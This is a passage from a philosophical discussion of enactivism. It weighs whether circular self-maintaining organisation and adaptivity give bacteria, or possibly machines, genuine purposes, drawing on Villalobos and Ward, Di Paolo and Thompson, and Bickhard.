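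Froese and Ziemke wanted engineers to avoid designing an agent explicitly, but if only present organisation matters, that can only be advice about what is likely to work. Enactivists also cannot dismiss a machine merely because a designer chose its limits. They have to show that those limits can be changed without changing the rest of the machine. For example, setting a robot vacuum cleaner to turn back at 30 per cent charge instead of 15 only shortens its trips. By contrast, nobody could change how much energy a bacterium needs to stay alive without changing its enzymes, its membrane or some other part of it.

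### Does maintaining oneself give one a purpose?

If Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward are right, a machine could pass every test on the list and still have no purposes. In *Living systems*, they argue that enactivists cannot infer from an organism's circular organisation that the organism is directed at anything. A circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. The environment is one more link in an animal's loop of sensing and moving. They suggest that we see the animal's activity as aimed at the environment because we watch from that part of the loop.

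Enactivists usually add that an organism responds to some things and not to others, as when a bacterium swims toward sucrose. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame also depends on oxygen but not on argon, and that water in a mug takes up material from tea leaves but not from the bag. Neither circularity nor selectivity alone gives a system purposes, so enactivists need to explain why the two together should. Villalobos and Ward claim only that this argument fails to show that organisms have purposes, not that organisms lack them.

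Part of the reply is that the objection concerns the wrong loop. The loop of sensing and acting does pass through the environment, but operational closure in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense depends on which processes sustain one another. A bacterium does nothing to sustain its supply of sugar, so the sugar lies outside the closed network. The network therefore has an inside, whatever boundary an observer finds convenient.

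A closed network still needs a direction, which adaptivity can supply. *Living systems* mentions adaptivity but leaves it aside. An adaptive system changes what it does depending on whether its precarious loop is heading towards continuing or stopping. Adaptivity also separates a bacterium from a flame. *Life as Plasmas* draws on the philosopher Mark Bickhard's distinction between simple and recursive self-maintenance. A flame sustains its own burning but cannot change how it burns when conditions worsen, whereas a bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling.

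The bacterium's activity varies with its own chances of surviving, which is a good reason to say that it can succeed or fail at something. It is a weaker reason to say that anything matters to the bacterium. A critic could describe the same switching as a more elaborate mechanism than the flame's, without mentioning purposes. She could still use the checklist, because its questions are all about what happens when someone stops a process, supplies help or moves a limit.
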